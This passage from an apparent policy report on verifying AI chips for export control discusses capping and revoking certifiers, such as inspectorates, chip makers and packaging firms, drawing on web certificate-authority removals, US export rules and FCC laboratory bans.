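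| Google's registry | Google | Google | Intel TDX |
| DCEA | The data centre's owner, by certifying the TPM | The data centre's owner | Intel TDX in the prototype |
| TEE Anchor | Any organisation | That organisation | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP; Arm's TEE in emulation only |
| Proof of Cloud | A majority of the alliance's members | The alliance, through its revocation list | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP |

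For confidential computing, endorsing the processor may be enough. If the processor is in a guarded building and nobody has stolen its key, the verifier can rely on the software in the protected virtual machine to catch a borrowed GPU report like the one in TEE.fail.

Export control is mainly concerned with GPUs, but the endorsement covers the server's processor. An operator could move all eight GPUs from an endorsed server to an unknown one, and the endorsed server's processor would still pass every check. TEE Anchor could in principle be extended to GPUs, because Sakurai's method works with any chip ID that a verifier can extract securely, and NVIDIA already certifies a unique identity for each GPU. An organisation could sign a certificate for that identity in the same way. The certificate would show that a trusted body had recorded the GPU as its own, but not which server the GPU was in,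 because the GPU's report isn't bound to its host. To establish both, a regulator would need endorsements for the GPU and the processor, and a trustworthy record of which GPU belonged with which processor.

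## Limiting how much one certifier can vouch for

In an organisation that uses TEE Anchor, one stolen key or bribed administrator could produce any number of false endorsements. A scheme can limit this damage in advance, using five kinds of cap:

- A cap by subject restricts a certifier to certain chips, regions or kinds of claim.
- A cap by volume sets how many chips it may endorse.
- A cap by duration makes its endorsements, or its right to issue them, lapse after a fixed time.
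- A cap by voting weight limits its share of the vote when several certifiers judge the same claim.
- A cap by common ownership makes certifiers with the same owner count as one.

### Quotas and expiry dates

Suppose a certifier fails, and it takes T months for someone to notice and revoke it. If it issues r endorsements a month and has a quota of Q, the number of chips it wrongly certifies, W, has an upper limit:

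$$W \le \min(rT,\ Q)$$

If a certifier endorses 2,000 chips a month, for example, a failure that lasts five months can produce at most 10,000 wrong endorsements. A quota of 5,000 endorsements halves that maximum. The actual number may be much lower, because an inspectorate with one careless employee still gets most chips right.

The rate in the formula is easy to misjudge. An inspectorate might visit 2,000 chips a month, but a thief with its key could sign endorsements without visiting any chips. At the 6 milliseconds TEE Anchor takes to enrol a machine, that would be 10,000 endorsements a minute. So the formula holds against theft only if someone other than the certifier enforces the rate or the quota.

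A verifier can't enforce a quota on its own, because it sees one endorsement at a time and can't tell whether it is the certifier's fiftieth or fifty-thousandth. A shared register could number the endorsements and reject any beyond the quota. Alternatively, the scheme could give each certifier a list of the 5,000 chip IDs it may endorse, perhaps those licensed for export to one country. Any verifier with the list could enforce it, and a smuggler would need one of the listed chips.

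A quota also stops an honest certifier once it runs out, which in this example would take two and a half months. Somebody then has to renew it, and it makes sense to check the past endorsements first. Most of the quota's value comes from forcing that check. If the check misses the failure, the certifier gets another 5,000 endorsements.

Some failures last for decades, as Crypto AG's did, and over that long a monthly limit on endorsements doesn't usefully limit the total issued. Expiry dates can still limit how many are in force at once. If every endorsement lapses after three months and the certifier can issue only 2,000 a month, it can never have more than 6,000 in force, however long the deception lasts. The drawback is that every legitimate chip needs a new endorsement four times a year.

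### Weighted votes

When several certifiers judge the same claim, a scheme may give more votes to those that inspect more thoroughly. If no certifier may hold more than 20 percent of the votes and acceptance requires at least 60 percent, at least three certifiers must agree, because two hold at most 40 percent between them. In general, the minimum number of certifiers that must agree is the threshold divided by the cap, rounded up.

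These figures also protect legitimate owners, because blocking a claim takes more than 40 percent of the votes and two hostile certifiers can't reach that. This depends on setting the threshold for acceptance at "at least 60 percent." If it were "more than 60 percent," at least four certifiers would have to agree, and two with 20 percent each could block any claim.

A 20 percent cap requires at least five certifiers, since four could hold only 80 percent of the votes. With exactly five, each has 20 percent and the rule is the same as requiring three of five. Weights can differ only if there are six or more certifiers.

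### How low a cap can go

Caps that are too low cause lock-outs. Suppose each chip goes to just one of m certifiers, which share the work equally. If one fails, the remaining m−1 must handle all the chips, so the cap must be at least 1/(m−1) of total demand. With four certifiers, that is a third.

| Certifiers | Normal share of each | Lowest cap that covers one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 100% |
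| 3 | 33% | 50% |
| 4 | 25% | 33% |
| 5 | 20% | 25% |
| 6 | 17% | 20% |

With two certifiers, no cap is possible, because either may have to do all the certifying if the other fails. To cover two simultaneous failures among m certifiers, each cap must be at least 1/(m−2) of the total, which is half when there are four certifiers.

This limit conflicts with the quota. If four certifiers normally endorse 2,000 chips a month each and one fails, the other three must endorse about 2,667 each. A quota of 5,000 chips would then last less than two months instead of two and a half. Somebody would have to check and renew the quotas more often just when the inspectors were busiest.

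Volume caps also suit some acceptance rules better than others. If each chip needs endorsements from k of m certifiers and one certifier fails, each remaining certifier must handle an average of k/(m−1) of the chips. Under a three-of-five rule, that is 75 percent, so a cap loose enough to allow it can add little to the protection the threshold already provides.

### Why chip makers escape the cap

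NVIDIA dominates the supply of AI GPUs. Suppose one maker supplies 80 percent of AI chips and a scheme lets each maker endorse at most a third of all chips. The scheme would refuse about 47 percent of all chips even if every one were genuine. Other makers couldn't endorse the refused chips because they have no record of the dominant firm's keys.

A scheme could instead limit what each of the maker's keys can vouch for. For its switch trays, NVIDIA already has a separate signing authority in each factory. If each factory's key were valid for only one chip model and three months' production, a thief who stole it could forge certificates only for that batch. This would not restrain a dishonest maker, which could sign new factory keys with its root key.

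Capping how much one company can vouch for can work for claims that several bodies can check, such as where a chip is, who holds it or how powerful it is. Packaging firms, which turn bare silicon into finished chips, could even help cap the maker. They know how many chips they have packaged, so a register could refuse any of the maker's certificates beyond that number.

### Packaging firms as certifiers

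The US government already relies on packaging firms to vouch for a different claim. The Bureau of Industry and Security runs export controls within the Commerce Department. Its *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), known as the foundry rule, addresses designers who understate what their chips can do. A foundry, which manufactures chips that other companies design, may be unable to judge a chip's final performance. Its contract may forbid it to analyse the design, and another firm may later package the silicon into something more powerful.

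The rule presumes that any logic chip made with a 16/14-nanometre or finer process is a controlled data-centre chip. The presumption does not apply if the designer is on an approved list or qualifies as "authorised", a status for designers from Taiwan and certain allied countries. For other designers, an approved packaging firm can overcome the presumption by stating that the finished chip has fewer than 30 billion transistors. If the chip has no high-bandwidth memory, the fast stacked memory used in AI chips, the limit rises to 35 billion for exports in 2027 and 40 billion from 2029. A foundry that packages the chip itself outside China and other restricted countries can make the same statement.

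This is an endorsement, although the regulation calls it an attestation, because it comes from a company instead of a device. The firm estimates the number of transistors by multiplying the area of the silicon by the number that the manufacturing process can fit into a square millimetre.

The January 2025 lists named 24 packaging firms and 33 designers, with Intel and IBM on both. The rule limits what a packaging firm can vouch for, but not how many chips it can vouch for, and a chip needs only one of the 24 firms to vouch for it. If each firm independently had a 2 percent chance of vouching falsely, the illustrative figure used earlier, the chance that at least one would do so would be about 38 percent. That probably overstates the danger, since a cheat who approached all 24 would attract attention. The Bureau of Industry and Security can also suspend or revoke a listing, and it excludes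 firms whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China.

From April 13, 2026, the rule was also to limit authorised status to 180 days after a designer applied for approval. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of Authorized Integrated Circuit (IC) Designer Status and Application Deadline* (2026) moved that date to December 31, partly because the bureau needed more time to process applications. Kevin Wolf, a former Commerce Department official, told S&P Global that the extension preserved the status quo for designers from allied countries. A scheme with 90-day endorsements could run into the same problem if its inspectors fell behind.

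For a while it was unclear whether the rule still applied. In May 2025 the bureau said it would not enforce a related rule on AI exports, and the chairman of the House Select Committee on China wrote that this had made the foundries' duties ambiguous. A new rule that took effect on November 19, 2026 keeps the system but narrows it. According to the National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), statements from packaging firms and foundries no longer overcome the presumption for designers located in, or with an ultimate parent in, China, other countries in the US restricted groups, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil. The packaging firms can still vouch for other designers' chips, so the tighter limit depends on who designed the chip.

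Another export rule has both an ownership condition and a volume cap. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) lets exporters apply to sell chips such as NVIDIA's H200 to China if an independent laboratory tests every shipment. The laboratory must have its headquarters in the United States, test there and have no financial interest in any party to the sale. It may test a sample, but it must choose the sample itself. Shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed half the number shipped to customers for use in the United States. This cap doesn't limit how many chips one laboratory may test, so a single laboratory could test them all.

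### Caps in web browsers

Browsers have been limiting certifiers for longer. Certificate authorities record the certificates they issue to websites in public logs, a system called Certificate Transparency, so that outsiders can spot false ones. Each log returns a signed receipt. Under Google's *Chrome Certificate Transparency Policy*, Chrome rejects a certificate unless it comes with receipts from at least two logs, or three if the certificate lasts more than 180 days. At least two of the logs must have different operators, so one company can't satisfy the rule alone, however many logs it runs.

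Until April 2022, one of the receipts had to come from a log run by Google. *Chrome CT Policy Update* (O'Brien, 2022) announced the change to requiring distinct operators. The old rule made every certificate authority depend on Google, but it also gave Google a copy of every certificate. According to Hardenize, a web security company, this copy guarded against a certificate authority conspiring with two log operators to keep a certificate secret. Hardenize also notes that fewer conspirators would be needed if the authority ran one of the logs, that one country might compel all of them, and that most logs run the same code. The distinct-operator rule covers only ownership, one of the six questions about independence in the earlier checklist.

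Browsers can also limit the websites that an authority may certify. Mozilla's *CA/Additional Trust Changes* records that Firefox accepts certificates from Kamu SM, a Turkish government authority, only for addresses ending in .tr. Firefox previously accepted them only for nine groups of these addresses, such as gov.tr and edu.tr. Kamu SM asked for the wider limit because a change in Turkish regulations had brought it private customers whom it had to turn away. Wilson (2022) opened the request to public discussion in *KamuSM request to Expand to .tr ccTLD*. When a participant asked why the original limit existed, Wilson found that Kamu SM had offered it. Wilson recommended approval less than four weeks after opening the discussion.

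ANSSI, a French government authority, was similarly limited to vouching for the addresses of 13 French territories, according to Mozilla. Chromium's *Certificate Blocklist* lists ANSSI under compromises and wrongly issued certificates, which suggests that this limit was a response to a failure.

Where a scheme stores such a limit affects whether other products apply it. Mozilla warns that its published file of trusted authorities omits some of its restrictions, which are in Firefox or its security library. A company that copies the file into another product could therefore trust Kamu SM for every website. Tunisia's TunTrust puts the limit in its issuing authority's certificate, which Wilson (2021) quotes. The certificate restricts the authority to .tn addresses, so copying the certificate also copies the limit. But whoever controls the root key could issue another certificate without the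 limit.

Limits by region protect websites better than they would protect chips. Firefox won't accept a certificate from Kamu SM for a German bank's website, so a failure at Kamu SM can't expose the bank's customers who use Firefox. But if an inspectorate could vouch only for chips in Malaysia, someone with its key could still get a chip in China accepted by certifying that it is in Malaysia. A list of permitted chip IDs would be a stronger limit, because someone with the key could get false claims accepted only for chips on the list.

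### Purpose-limited trust anchors

A verifier for AI chips would need a standard way to store such limits. *Concise TA Stores (CoTS)*, an IETF draft by Wallace, Housley and colleagues (2026), proposes one. It groups trust anchors into stores, each of which can be limited by device vendor or model, by purpose, such as checking attestations, and by which claims it covers. In one example, a company's key can verify claims only about one named piece of software. A verifier could use these restrictions to accept NVIDIA's key only for the identity of NVIDIA chips and an inspectorate's key only for location.

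The draft's restrictions are optional, so a trust anchor with none of them is valid for everything. The format has no field for a quota, and enforcing one would require someone to keep count. Wallace and colleagues also leave the rules for evaluating permitted and excluded claims to a later specification. Until then, two verifiers might apply the same restriction differently. Work on the draft has been slow, and the December 2023 version expired before the July 2026 revision.

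### One certifier under two names

Capping how much each certifier can vouch for gives its owner a reason to split it into two. The table shows what the owner would gain from a second name that the scheme treats as an independent certifier.

| Cap on one name | What two names can do |
|---|---|
| Subject: one list of chip IDs | Nothing extra, unless the second name has a different list |
| Volume: 5,000 chips | Certify 10,000 |
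| Duration: 180 days' temporary status | Keep going for 360 days, if the second name applies when the first expires |
| Voting weight: 20%, with a 60% threshold | Cast 40% of the votes, so one accomplice is enough |
| Ownership: at least two operators | Satisfy the rule alone |

A certifier operating under a second name would get a second quota, raising the possible loss in the earlier example from 5,000 chips back to 10,000. With a third name, it could win the vote alone. The other caps therefore depend on an ownership rule that gives all names with the same ultimate owner one quota, one time limit and one share of the vote.

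Such a rule works only if the scheme knows who owns whom, and existing schemes mostly rely on companies to disclose this. CustomsMobile's *Supplement No. 4 to Part 748* shows that applicants for the foundry rule's lists must give every name they do business under. Under Google's *Certificate Transparency Log Policy*, a new log operator asserts that it is independent of existing operators and must report any change. WoSign ignored a similar disclosure rule when it bought StartCom.

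Requiring a track record makes it harder for a certifier to create a false second identity. The foundry rule's lists are open only to firms that have designed, packaged or tested chips or have credible plans to do so, and several government agencies review each application. A newly created shell company would struggle to pass. But an owner could buy a certifier that had already passed and had a real track record.

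Examining how certifiers operate may reveal what they don't disclose. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) describes how the November 2026 rule treats data centres that serve Chinese companies. The rule limits computing power and applies the limit jointly to sites that work as a single pool, so splitting chips between two such buildings doesn't avoid it. A chip scheme could similarly count two certifiers as one if they shared staff, signing systems or premises.

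A scheme can also be designed to withstand one pair of certifiers that secretly share an owner. With five equal certifiers, raising the threshold from 60 to 80 percent means the pair needs two accomplices, so three separate owners must again agree. At the illustrative 5 percent refusal rate, however, this raises lock-out from 0.12 to 2.3 percent. With a simple majority of seven equal certifiers, the pair would also need two accomplices, and lock-out would be only about 0.02 percent. But the scheme would have to find seven qualified bodies and investigate the ownership of each one it added.

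## Finding and revoking a failed certifier

The damage a failed certifier can do depends partly on how long verifiers keep accepting its signature. Someone has to notice the failure, someone with authority has to decide what to do, and the decision has to reach every verifier.

Finding a failed certifier can take much longer than blocking it. On April 30, 2025, the Indian web certificate authority eMudhra generated keys for eight intermediate certificates, which let their holder certify websites or software. Help Net Security's *eMudhra security blunder left trusted CA signing keys exposed to anyone* (2026) reports that a faulty script made every private key a number below 256 instead of a random number of more than 100 digits. Another authority, Sectigo, also signed all eight certificates in May 2025. Nobody reported the problem until October 17, 2026, when a researcher known as Wayne ran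 a check on a public database of certificates. Anyone could have guessed the keys during the previous 535 days. According to Jackson's *Compromised eMudhra Intermediate Certificates*, Mozilla received the report at 20:06 UTC and had blocked the certificates in Firefox by 22:59.

### Noticing a failure

Public append-only logs, like those browsers require for web certificates, expose a certifier's false statements to public inspection. The log's operator hashes the entries in pairs, then hashes those hashes in pairs, and repeats this until one hash remains, which it signs and publishes. Changing any old entry would change that final hash. Anyone who kept an earlier final hash can ask for a short proof that the log still contains everything it did then. In a log of a million entries, it takes about 20 hashes to prove that a particular entry is there.

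If chip verifiers accepted an inspectorate's endorsement only with a receipt from such a log, a thief with the inspectorate's key would have to publish every false endorsement. The inspectorate could then find them by comparing the log with its record of visits. But competitors could learn from a log of chip IDs and locations how much computing power each owner has. Publishing a keyed hash of each ID instead would prevent this, though only people with the hash key could then search the log.

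Public logs work well for websites because a website's owner knows which certificates it asked for and has good reason to look for others. In 2015, MCS Holdings, an Egyptian company, created certificates for Google's domains after the Chinese authority CNNIC gave it the power to certify any site. Google (2015) found no sign of abuse but said the case showed again why public logs were critical. Chip smuggling has no comparable victim to watch the log, so a chip scheme would have to pay somebody to read it. The eMudhra certificates were also public, and a laptop could recover their keys in under a second, but nobody reported doing so for almost 18 months.

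Duplicate chip IDs can reveal a copied key. If machines in two countries present the same ID within an hour, at least one of them is using an ID that isn't its own. Verifiers have to pool their records to spot duplicates, unless they all use one service, as many do with NVIDIA's. The method is better at catching outside thieves than dishonest owners, because an owner can switch off the original chip while using the copy.

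Random re-inspection can catch a certifier that is mistaken or corrupt, provided a different body does it and chooses the sample itself. If a fraction d of a certifier's endorsements are false, the chance of finding at least one in a random sample of s chips is about

$$1-(1-d)^s$$

If 5 percent of endorsements are false, inspectors who visit 59 randomly chosen chips have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one false endorsement. If 1 percent are false, they must visit 299 chips for the same chance. If only 10 in a group of 10,000 are false, they must visit about 2,600.

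Disagreements between certifiers can also be checked in schemes that use several per claim. With five independent certifiers and the illustrative rates used earlier (2 percent for false endorsements and 5 percent for wrongful refusals), about 23 percent of legitimate chips would get at least one refusal, so a single refusal means little. It is more suspicious when one certifier endorses a chip that the other four refuse, which happens with 9 percent of false claims and only about 3 in 100,000 true ones. Even so, if one claim in 1,000 is false, about a quarter of these splits would involve a legitimate chip. A certifier that is repeatedly alone in endorsing chips deserves an investigation.

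Investigators also have to rule out innocent causes. NVIDIA warned that some of its Hopper GPUs could fail attestation after a repair that permanently disables a faulty memory channel by programming fuses. The GPU still works normally, but the repair changes its measurements, and some driver versions don't account for the new values.

### Who may act, and on what evidence

A certifier's failure is unusually easy to prove when its private key has been stolen or can be guessed, because anyone who has the key can sign a message with it. *eMudhra Intermediate CA Compromise* (2026) reports that Wayne signed the message "We have a problem here - Wayne" with each of the eight private keys. Anyone could check the signatures against the public certificates without trusting Wayne. An inspector who takes bribes or a laboratory that misses a flaw leaves no such proof, so somebody has to re-examine the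 chips and hear the certifier's side.

Browser makers put much of the burden of proof on the certifier. Google's *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security* (2025) states that an authority's value to Chrome's users must exceed the risk of keeping it. After the eMudhra failure, Google also restricted an eMudhra root that had not signed the weak certificates. Chrome Root Program's *Upcoming change for eMudhra CA certificates included in the Chrome Root Store* (2026) explains that eMudhra had not convincingly shown that the risk was confined to the known weak keys. This standard is sensible when customers can go to another certifier, but much harsher when only one certifier exists for the claim.

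Each browser maker decides which certificates to block for its own users. Google and Mozilla blocked the eight certificates on October 17, Apple on October 19 and Microsoft on October 20. States sharing one list of trusted certifiers would need a common rule for removing them, because otherwise a single hostile member could disable another state's chips by removing its certifier. Baker and colleagues suggest that several parties should have to approve any enforcement action when a verification mechanism is also used for enforcement. But a thief with a certifier's key can keep signing endorsements while the parties vote.

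One way to reconcile speed and safety is to let any one body suspend a certifier for a short time but require a quorum to revoke it. Suppose there are five certifiers, and up to two may be dishonest. Any of them can suspend another for 14 days. The four that aren't suspended then vote, and three must agree to revoke. If the suspended certifier is honest, the dishonest ones have at most two votes, which is too few to revoke it. If it is dishonest, at least three of the four voters are honest, and they can revoke it if they find the evidence convincing.

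Dishonest certifiers could still suspend an honest one repeatedly. If each may suspend the same certifier only once a year without the quorum's support, two dishonest certifiers can keep it suspended for at most 28 days a year. A suspension should normally stop only new endorsements, because cancelling the old ones would let a single accusation lock out every owner who relied on that certifier. No published chip scheme appears to divide the powers this way.

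NVIDIA can already suspend reference files. NVIDIA's *GPU Claims* states that a certificate revoked with the reason "CERT_HOLD" produces a warning in the attestation result. NVIDIA's *Secure AI Compatibility Matrix* has a column for this status for each supported combination of firmware and driver. But NVIDIA alone decides whether to impose a hold, lift it or make the revocation permanent.

### Getting the decision to every verifier

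| Method | How the verifier finds out | How long a revoked certificate may still pass |
|---|---|---|
| Revocation list | It downloads a signed list of revoked certificates | Until it fetches a new list |
| List pushed with software | The software's maker sends the list to every copy | Usually hours, if the software is online |
| Online status check | It asks the issuer about each certificate | Up to 24 hours in NVIDIA's sample answer |
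| Short-lived certificate | It doesn't need to, because the certificate soon expires | Until expiry |

Revocation lists suit data centres with poor or restricted connections, because a verifier can store a list and use it offline. The main weakness is that the stored copy can be out of date. After Intel revoked the key used in the TEE.fail researchers' public demonstration, it warned that the sample verification tool supplied with the demonstration would still accept the forgeries, because the tool came with an old list. Intel has operators set up a caching service for its lists and other verification data, so a verifier that suspects the operator should fetch the list itself or insist on one with a recent date.

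An online check gives fresher information. NVIDIA's *API Documentation* shows the service returning "good", "revoked" or "unknown" for a certificate, along with the time that answer expires. A verifier can include a nonce in its request to prevent an attacker from replaying an old "good" answer. The key that signs these answers also needs protection. In NVIDIA's example, the certificate for that key was valid for three years and carried an instruction not to check whether it had been revoked. Someone who stole the key and controlled the verifier's network connection could have reported revoked GPUs as good until the certificate expired.

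Online checks also make the verifier dependent on the issuer. NVIDIA told customers to prepare to use API keys for its attestation services, which gives NVIDIA a way to refuse a particular verifier. For sites cut off from the internet, NVIDIA's *Customer-Managed Attestation* offers a local service that stores reference files and status answers, under an agreement with NVIDIA. Those stored answers can go out of date, as a revocation list can.

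Short-lived certificates let a certifier withdraw an endorsement without notifying verifiers. If an endorsement lasts seven days, the certifier only has to stop renewing it. But someone who steals the certifier's key can renew it too, so verifiers still need another way to learn that they should stop trusting that key.

A revocation can miss some products because many programs that use the web's certificates never check for it. Jackson therefore advised that programs that always check, and refuse a certificate if they can't, needed no change, and that those able to block a single intermediate should do so. For the rest, Mozilla removed the whole root from the list it supplies to other software, knowing that some servers would stop working for those users. A chip scheme could avoid this by requiring every verifier to refuse a chip when it cannot get a recent status, though this would cause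 more lock-outs.

### Cut-off dates and backdating

If a certifier has become unreliable but most of its earlier endorsements are probably sound, verifiers can refuse only those issued after a cut-off date. They can't rely on the date in the endorsement, because the certifier writes it. Tom's Hardware's *WoSign, StartCom Certificates Won't Work In Chrome 61 And Beyond* reports that WoSign had backdated certificates to avoid an earlier deadline. So when Mozilla set a cut-off for WoSign in 2016, it threatened to remove WoSign immediately and permanently if it found any more backdating.

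Chrome now dates a certificate by the timestamp on the receipt that a public log signs when it accepts the certificate. A failed authority can put any date in the certificate but can't sign the log's receipt. Chrome uses the earliest receipt, so one dishonest log operator could backdate a receipt to help an authority get a certificate past the cut-off, though people watching the log might notice an old date on a new entry.

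None of the published formats for endorsing a chip's owner or location requires a log receipt. In Intel's ownership endorsements and in TEE Anchor's certificates, the signer supplies the dates. A regulator that announced a cut-off date for an inspectorate's endorsements therefore could not reliably enforce it unless someone else had recorded each endorsement when it was made.

The regulator could instead list existing endorsements and continue to accept them. When Google removed CNNIC's root in 2015, it made a list of CNNIC's existing certificates so that people who relied on them would not see warnings (Virus Bulletin, *Google 'suspends' CNNIC from Chrome's certificate store*, 2015). For chips, the list would contain chip IDs, compiled from records that the failed certifier couldn't alter.

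A cut-off date does little against a thief unless it falls before the theft. If someone stole the inspectorate's key in March and the cut-off is in May, two months of forgeries remain valid. Announcing a cut-off in advance creates a similar problem with a dishonest certifier. Google announced on May 30, 2025, that Chrome would refuse new certificates from Chunghwa Telecom and Netlock after July 31, and noted that websites could postpone the effect by getting another certificate from them before then. Such notice is harmless when the authority is merely careless, but a corrupt inspectorate could use the two months to endorse smuggled chips for bribes.

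Legitimate chips that lose their endorsement need a new one from another certifier. That certifier can't just copy the failed one's records, because they include the false endorsements. Suppose the failed inspectorate had 6,000 endorsements in force, issued at 2,000 a month, and the remaining inspectorates can together visit 1,500 extra chips a month. Checking every chip would take four months. If a log showed that the thief got the key a month before the theft was discovered, the inspectorates could visit only the 2,000 chips endorsed since then and finish in about six weeks.

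### How browsers have removed certificate authorities

| Authority | What went wrong | How browsers withdrew trust | Older certificates |
|---|---|---|---|
| DigiNotar (2011) | An intruder issued at least 531 false certificates | Removed the roots within days of the public report | Refused |
| CNNIC (2015) | It gave an unfit company power to certify any site | Chrome removed the root | Accepted from a list |
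| Symantec (2017–18) | Years of faulty issuance and supervision | Chrome withdrew trust in two stages, in April and October 2018 | Refused in stages |
| Entrust (2024) | Repeated failures to follow the rules and correct mistakes | Chrome set a cut-off of November 11, 2024 | Accepted until expiry |
| Chunghwa Telecom and Netlock (2025) | A similar pattern | Chrome set a cut-off of July 31, 2025 | Accepted until expiry |
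| eMudhra (2026) | Eight guessable keys | Chrome blocked six website intermediates at once, then removed one root and set a cut-off of November 16 for another | Refused under the removed root; accepted until expiry under the other |

DigiNotar, a Dutch company, discovered the intrusion in July 2011 and revoked the false certificates it found, but did not tell the public. It missed one for Google's sites, which came to light in late August after someone had used it against people in Iran. Browser makers couldn't safely block only the false certificates, because poor logging left their exact number uncertain even after an investigation had identified 531, according to ITLDC's *When a Certificate Authority Loses Public Trust*. Trusting only certificates issued before a cut-off date would have been no safer, because nobody could say which ones were genuine. Browser makers therefore stopped trusting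 DigiNotar altogether, but Microsoft delayed the update in the Netherlands by about a week at the request of the Dutch government, which depended on DigiNotar.

Symantec was a much larger certifier. By one widely reported estimate, its authorities had issued more than 30 percent of the web's valid certificates in 2015. Google's engineers proposed restrictions in March 2017, but Chrome did not reject the last certificates from Symantec's old system until October 2018. Meanwhile, its rival DigiCert bought the business and issued replacements. Taking 19 months was tolerable because the main evidence was of poor supervision, but it would have been reckless if a thief had held the keys.

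Entrust was far smaller, though its customers included large banks. Google announced its decision to distrust Entrust in June 2024, more than four months before the cut-off. Competitors advertised to Entrust's customers, as eMudhra did in *Entrust SSL Certificates are Distrusted by Google Chrome*. In 2026, eMudhra announced that it would itself leave the global market for website certificates. It estimated that about 30,000 customer certificates needed replacing, although it said nobody had used the eight weak keys to issue customer certificates.

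How quickly an authority was removed depended on how many people relied on it as well as on how dangerous its failure was. A dominant chip maker would be harder to remove than Symantec, whose customers only had to replace a certificate file.

### Testing laboratories removed for their ownership

Governments also remove certifiers that have made no known mistake. The US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) relies on recognised private laboratories to test electronic devices before sale. Since September 2025, its rules have barred laboratories that are at least 10 percent owned, or otherwise controlled, by a "prohibited entity" such as the Chinese government. On September 8, the FCC (2025) began proceedings against seven laboratories. By the end of April 2026, the FCC (2026) had withdrawn recognition from, or denied it to, 23 laboratories.

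The case of CTTL, a test laboratory in Beijing, shows how revocation works. According to the FCC's *Order Withdrawing Recognition as an Accredited Test Laboratory* (2026), CTTL's tests had contributed to thousands of equipment certifications since 2007. The FCC gave notice on September 8, 2025, received a reply on October 14, opened a formal proceeding ten days later and received a second reply in November. It withdrew recognition on February 12, 2026, five months after the notice. CTTL called the action discriminatory and said there was no evidence that its work was poor or insecure. But it confirmed that it was wholly owned by the Chinese state, which was sufficient grounds for withdrawal under the FCC's rule.

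A fixed ownership limit makes decisions easier to predict, but it can remove a certifier whose minority owner has little influence. D'Attaray (2026), in *FCC Removes Chinese Lab From Device Testing Program Over State-Owned Stake*, reports on a Shenzhen laboratory in which a Chinese state company held 15 percent. The Swiss testing group SGS held the rest through a subsidiary, which appointed seven of the ten directors and chose the general manager. The FCC still withdrew recognition on November 13, 2026, because the state company's stake exceeded the 10 percent limit.

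Both orders exclude only tests performed after the date of withdrawal. The CTTL order doesn't require independent proof of when a test took place, so the cut-off seems to depend partly on the laboratory's own reports. That may be acceptable for a laboratory removed over its ownership, but it would be a poor safeguard against one that falsifies results. The FCC (2026) opened a separate case in June over apparently deliberate false test results.

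The FCC allowed far more time when it voted in October 2026 to ban all laboratories in mainland China, since that ban begins on December 1, 2028. The Straits Times' *US agency votes to ban all Chinese labs from testing US electronics* reports that 82 percent of devices were tested in China in 2025 and about 4 percent in the United States. Steptoe's *FCC Adopts Geographic Limits on Equipment Testing, Bans Chinese Labs* (2026) says that devices certified before the ban begins will not need retesting.

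### What a chip maker can revoke

A website can replace its key and certificate in minutes and switch to another authority. A GPU has keys that its maker built in, and only that maker can say that they are genuine. The consequences depend on what the maker revokes:

| What the maker revokes | Legitimate hardware that fails | What the owner needs |
|---|---|---|
| A firmware version | Every machine still running it | A newer version |
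| One chip's certificate | The chip whose key leaked | New keys if its built-in secret is safe; otherwise a new chip |
| An intermediate key | Every device certified under it | A new certificate from the maker |
| The root | Every chip that relies on it for attestation | New certificates, and verifiers that have stored a new root |

Flawed firmware is the easiest of these to deal with. Intel's *Trusted Computing Base Recovery Attestation* describes a procedure in which Intel releases corrected components, operators install them, and Intel updates its signed data on which versions are current. AMD's attestation keys already change with the firmware version. NVIDIA can revoke a bad driver without revoking the GPU because, according to NVIDIA's *Releases*, its status service covers certificates for the reference files as well as for the H100 and the switches.

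Intel's data don't always change as soon as a flaw becomes public. A verifier can request "early" or "standard" data from Intel. The standard version is the default and can arrive up to 12 months after the early one, a delay meant to give operators time to update. But Fortanix, a security company, notes that both versions were valid at once and that a verifier relying only on Intel's root could not originally tell them apart. An operator that hadn't installed the update could have supplied the older file and passed. Earlier versions had overlapped by six weeks at most. A verifier can protect itself by requesting the early data directly from Intel.

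Intel can also retire a whole product this way. Once Intel stops servicing a processor, that processor gets no positive results from Intel after the next recovery event, even if nobody has found a flaw in it.

When one chip's key leaks, the maker can revoke that chip's certificate without affecting other chips. NVIDIA recommends that users stop using a GPU with a revoked certificate and get a replacement. The owner may have done nothing wrong, since a thief might have copied the key during shipping or while someone else owned the chip.

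### Why an update can't replace a secret in silicon

Whether a chip can recover from a leak depends on which secret leaked. Intel notes that most of what its protection depends on can be updated, but not the processor's circuits or the fuses that hold its keys. In simplified form, a chip computes its attestation key K from a fused secret S and the firmware version v:

$$K_v = \mathrm{KDF}(S, v)$$

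KDF is a one-way function, so someone who learns one key can't compute S from it. If K for version 7 leaks, the maker can release version 8, revoke the old key and certify the new one, which the thief can't compute. If S itself leaks, the thief can compute the keys for version 8 and every later version. This is why AMD can't repair a Milan processor whose root seed has leaked.

Giving the chip a new random secret through an update doesn't solve the problem either, even if the chip can store it. The maker would have to know that the request for a new certificate came from the real chip. Over a network, the chip can prove that only by using the old secret, which the thief also has. Somebody the maker trusts would therefore have to go to the machine or receive it at a workshop.

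Intel servers are better off in one respect, because a factory reset gives them a new identity. A reset might therefore replace a key extracted from memory, as long as the fused secrets that prove the processor genuine have not leaked. Intel doesn't seem to have published a clear procedure for this case. In *How to recover trust in Intel TDX platform*, a post on Intel's forum, Elod asked which recovery methods the company supports after a TEE.fail attack, what steps they involve and how long they take.

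### Revoking an intermediate key or a root

A thief with an intermediate key can issue certificates for chips that don't exist, so revoking individual certificates won't stop the forgeries. The maker has to revoke the intermediate, which also makes every real device under it fail attestation. The number of devices affected depends on how many the maker placed under each intermediate. Intel has only two intermediates for processors, so revoking either could affect a large share of Intel servers. Revoking one of NVIDIA's factory authorities for switch trays would affect only the devices certified by that factory.

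The maker can recover from the theft of an intermediate's signing key if it kept a list of the keys it put into real chips. It would create a new intermediate, sign new certificates for the listed keys and send them to the chips' owners. The thief's invented chips would get no new certificates because their keys are not on the list. The secrets in the real chips are still safe, so nobody has to replace hardware. No maker appears to have done this publicly for AI chips, so it is hard to say whether it would take days or months.

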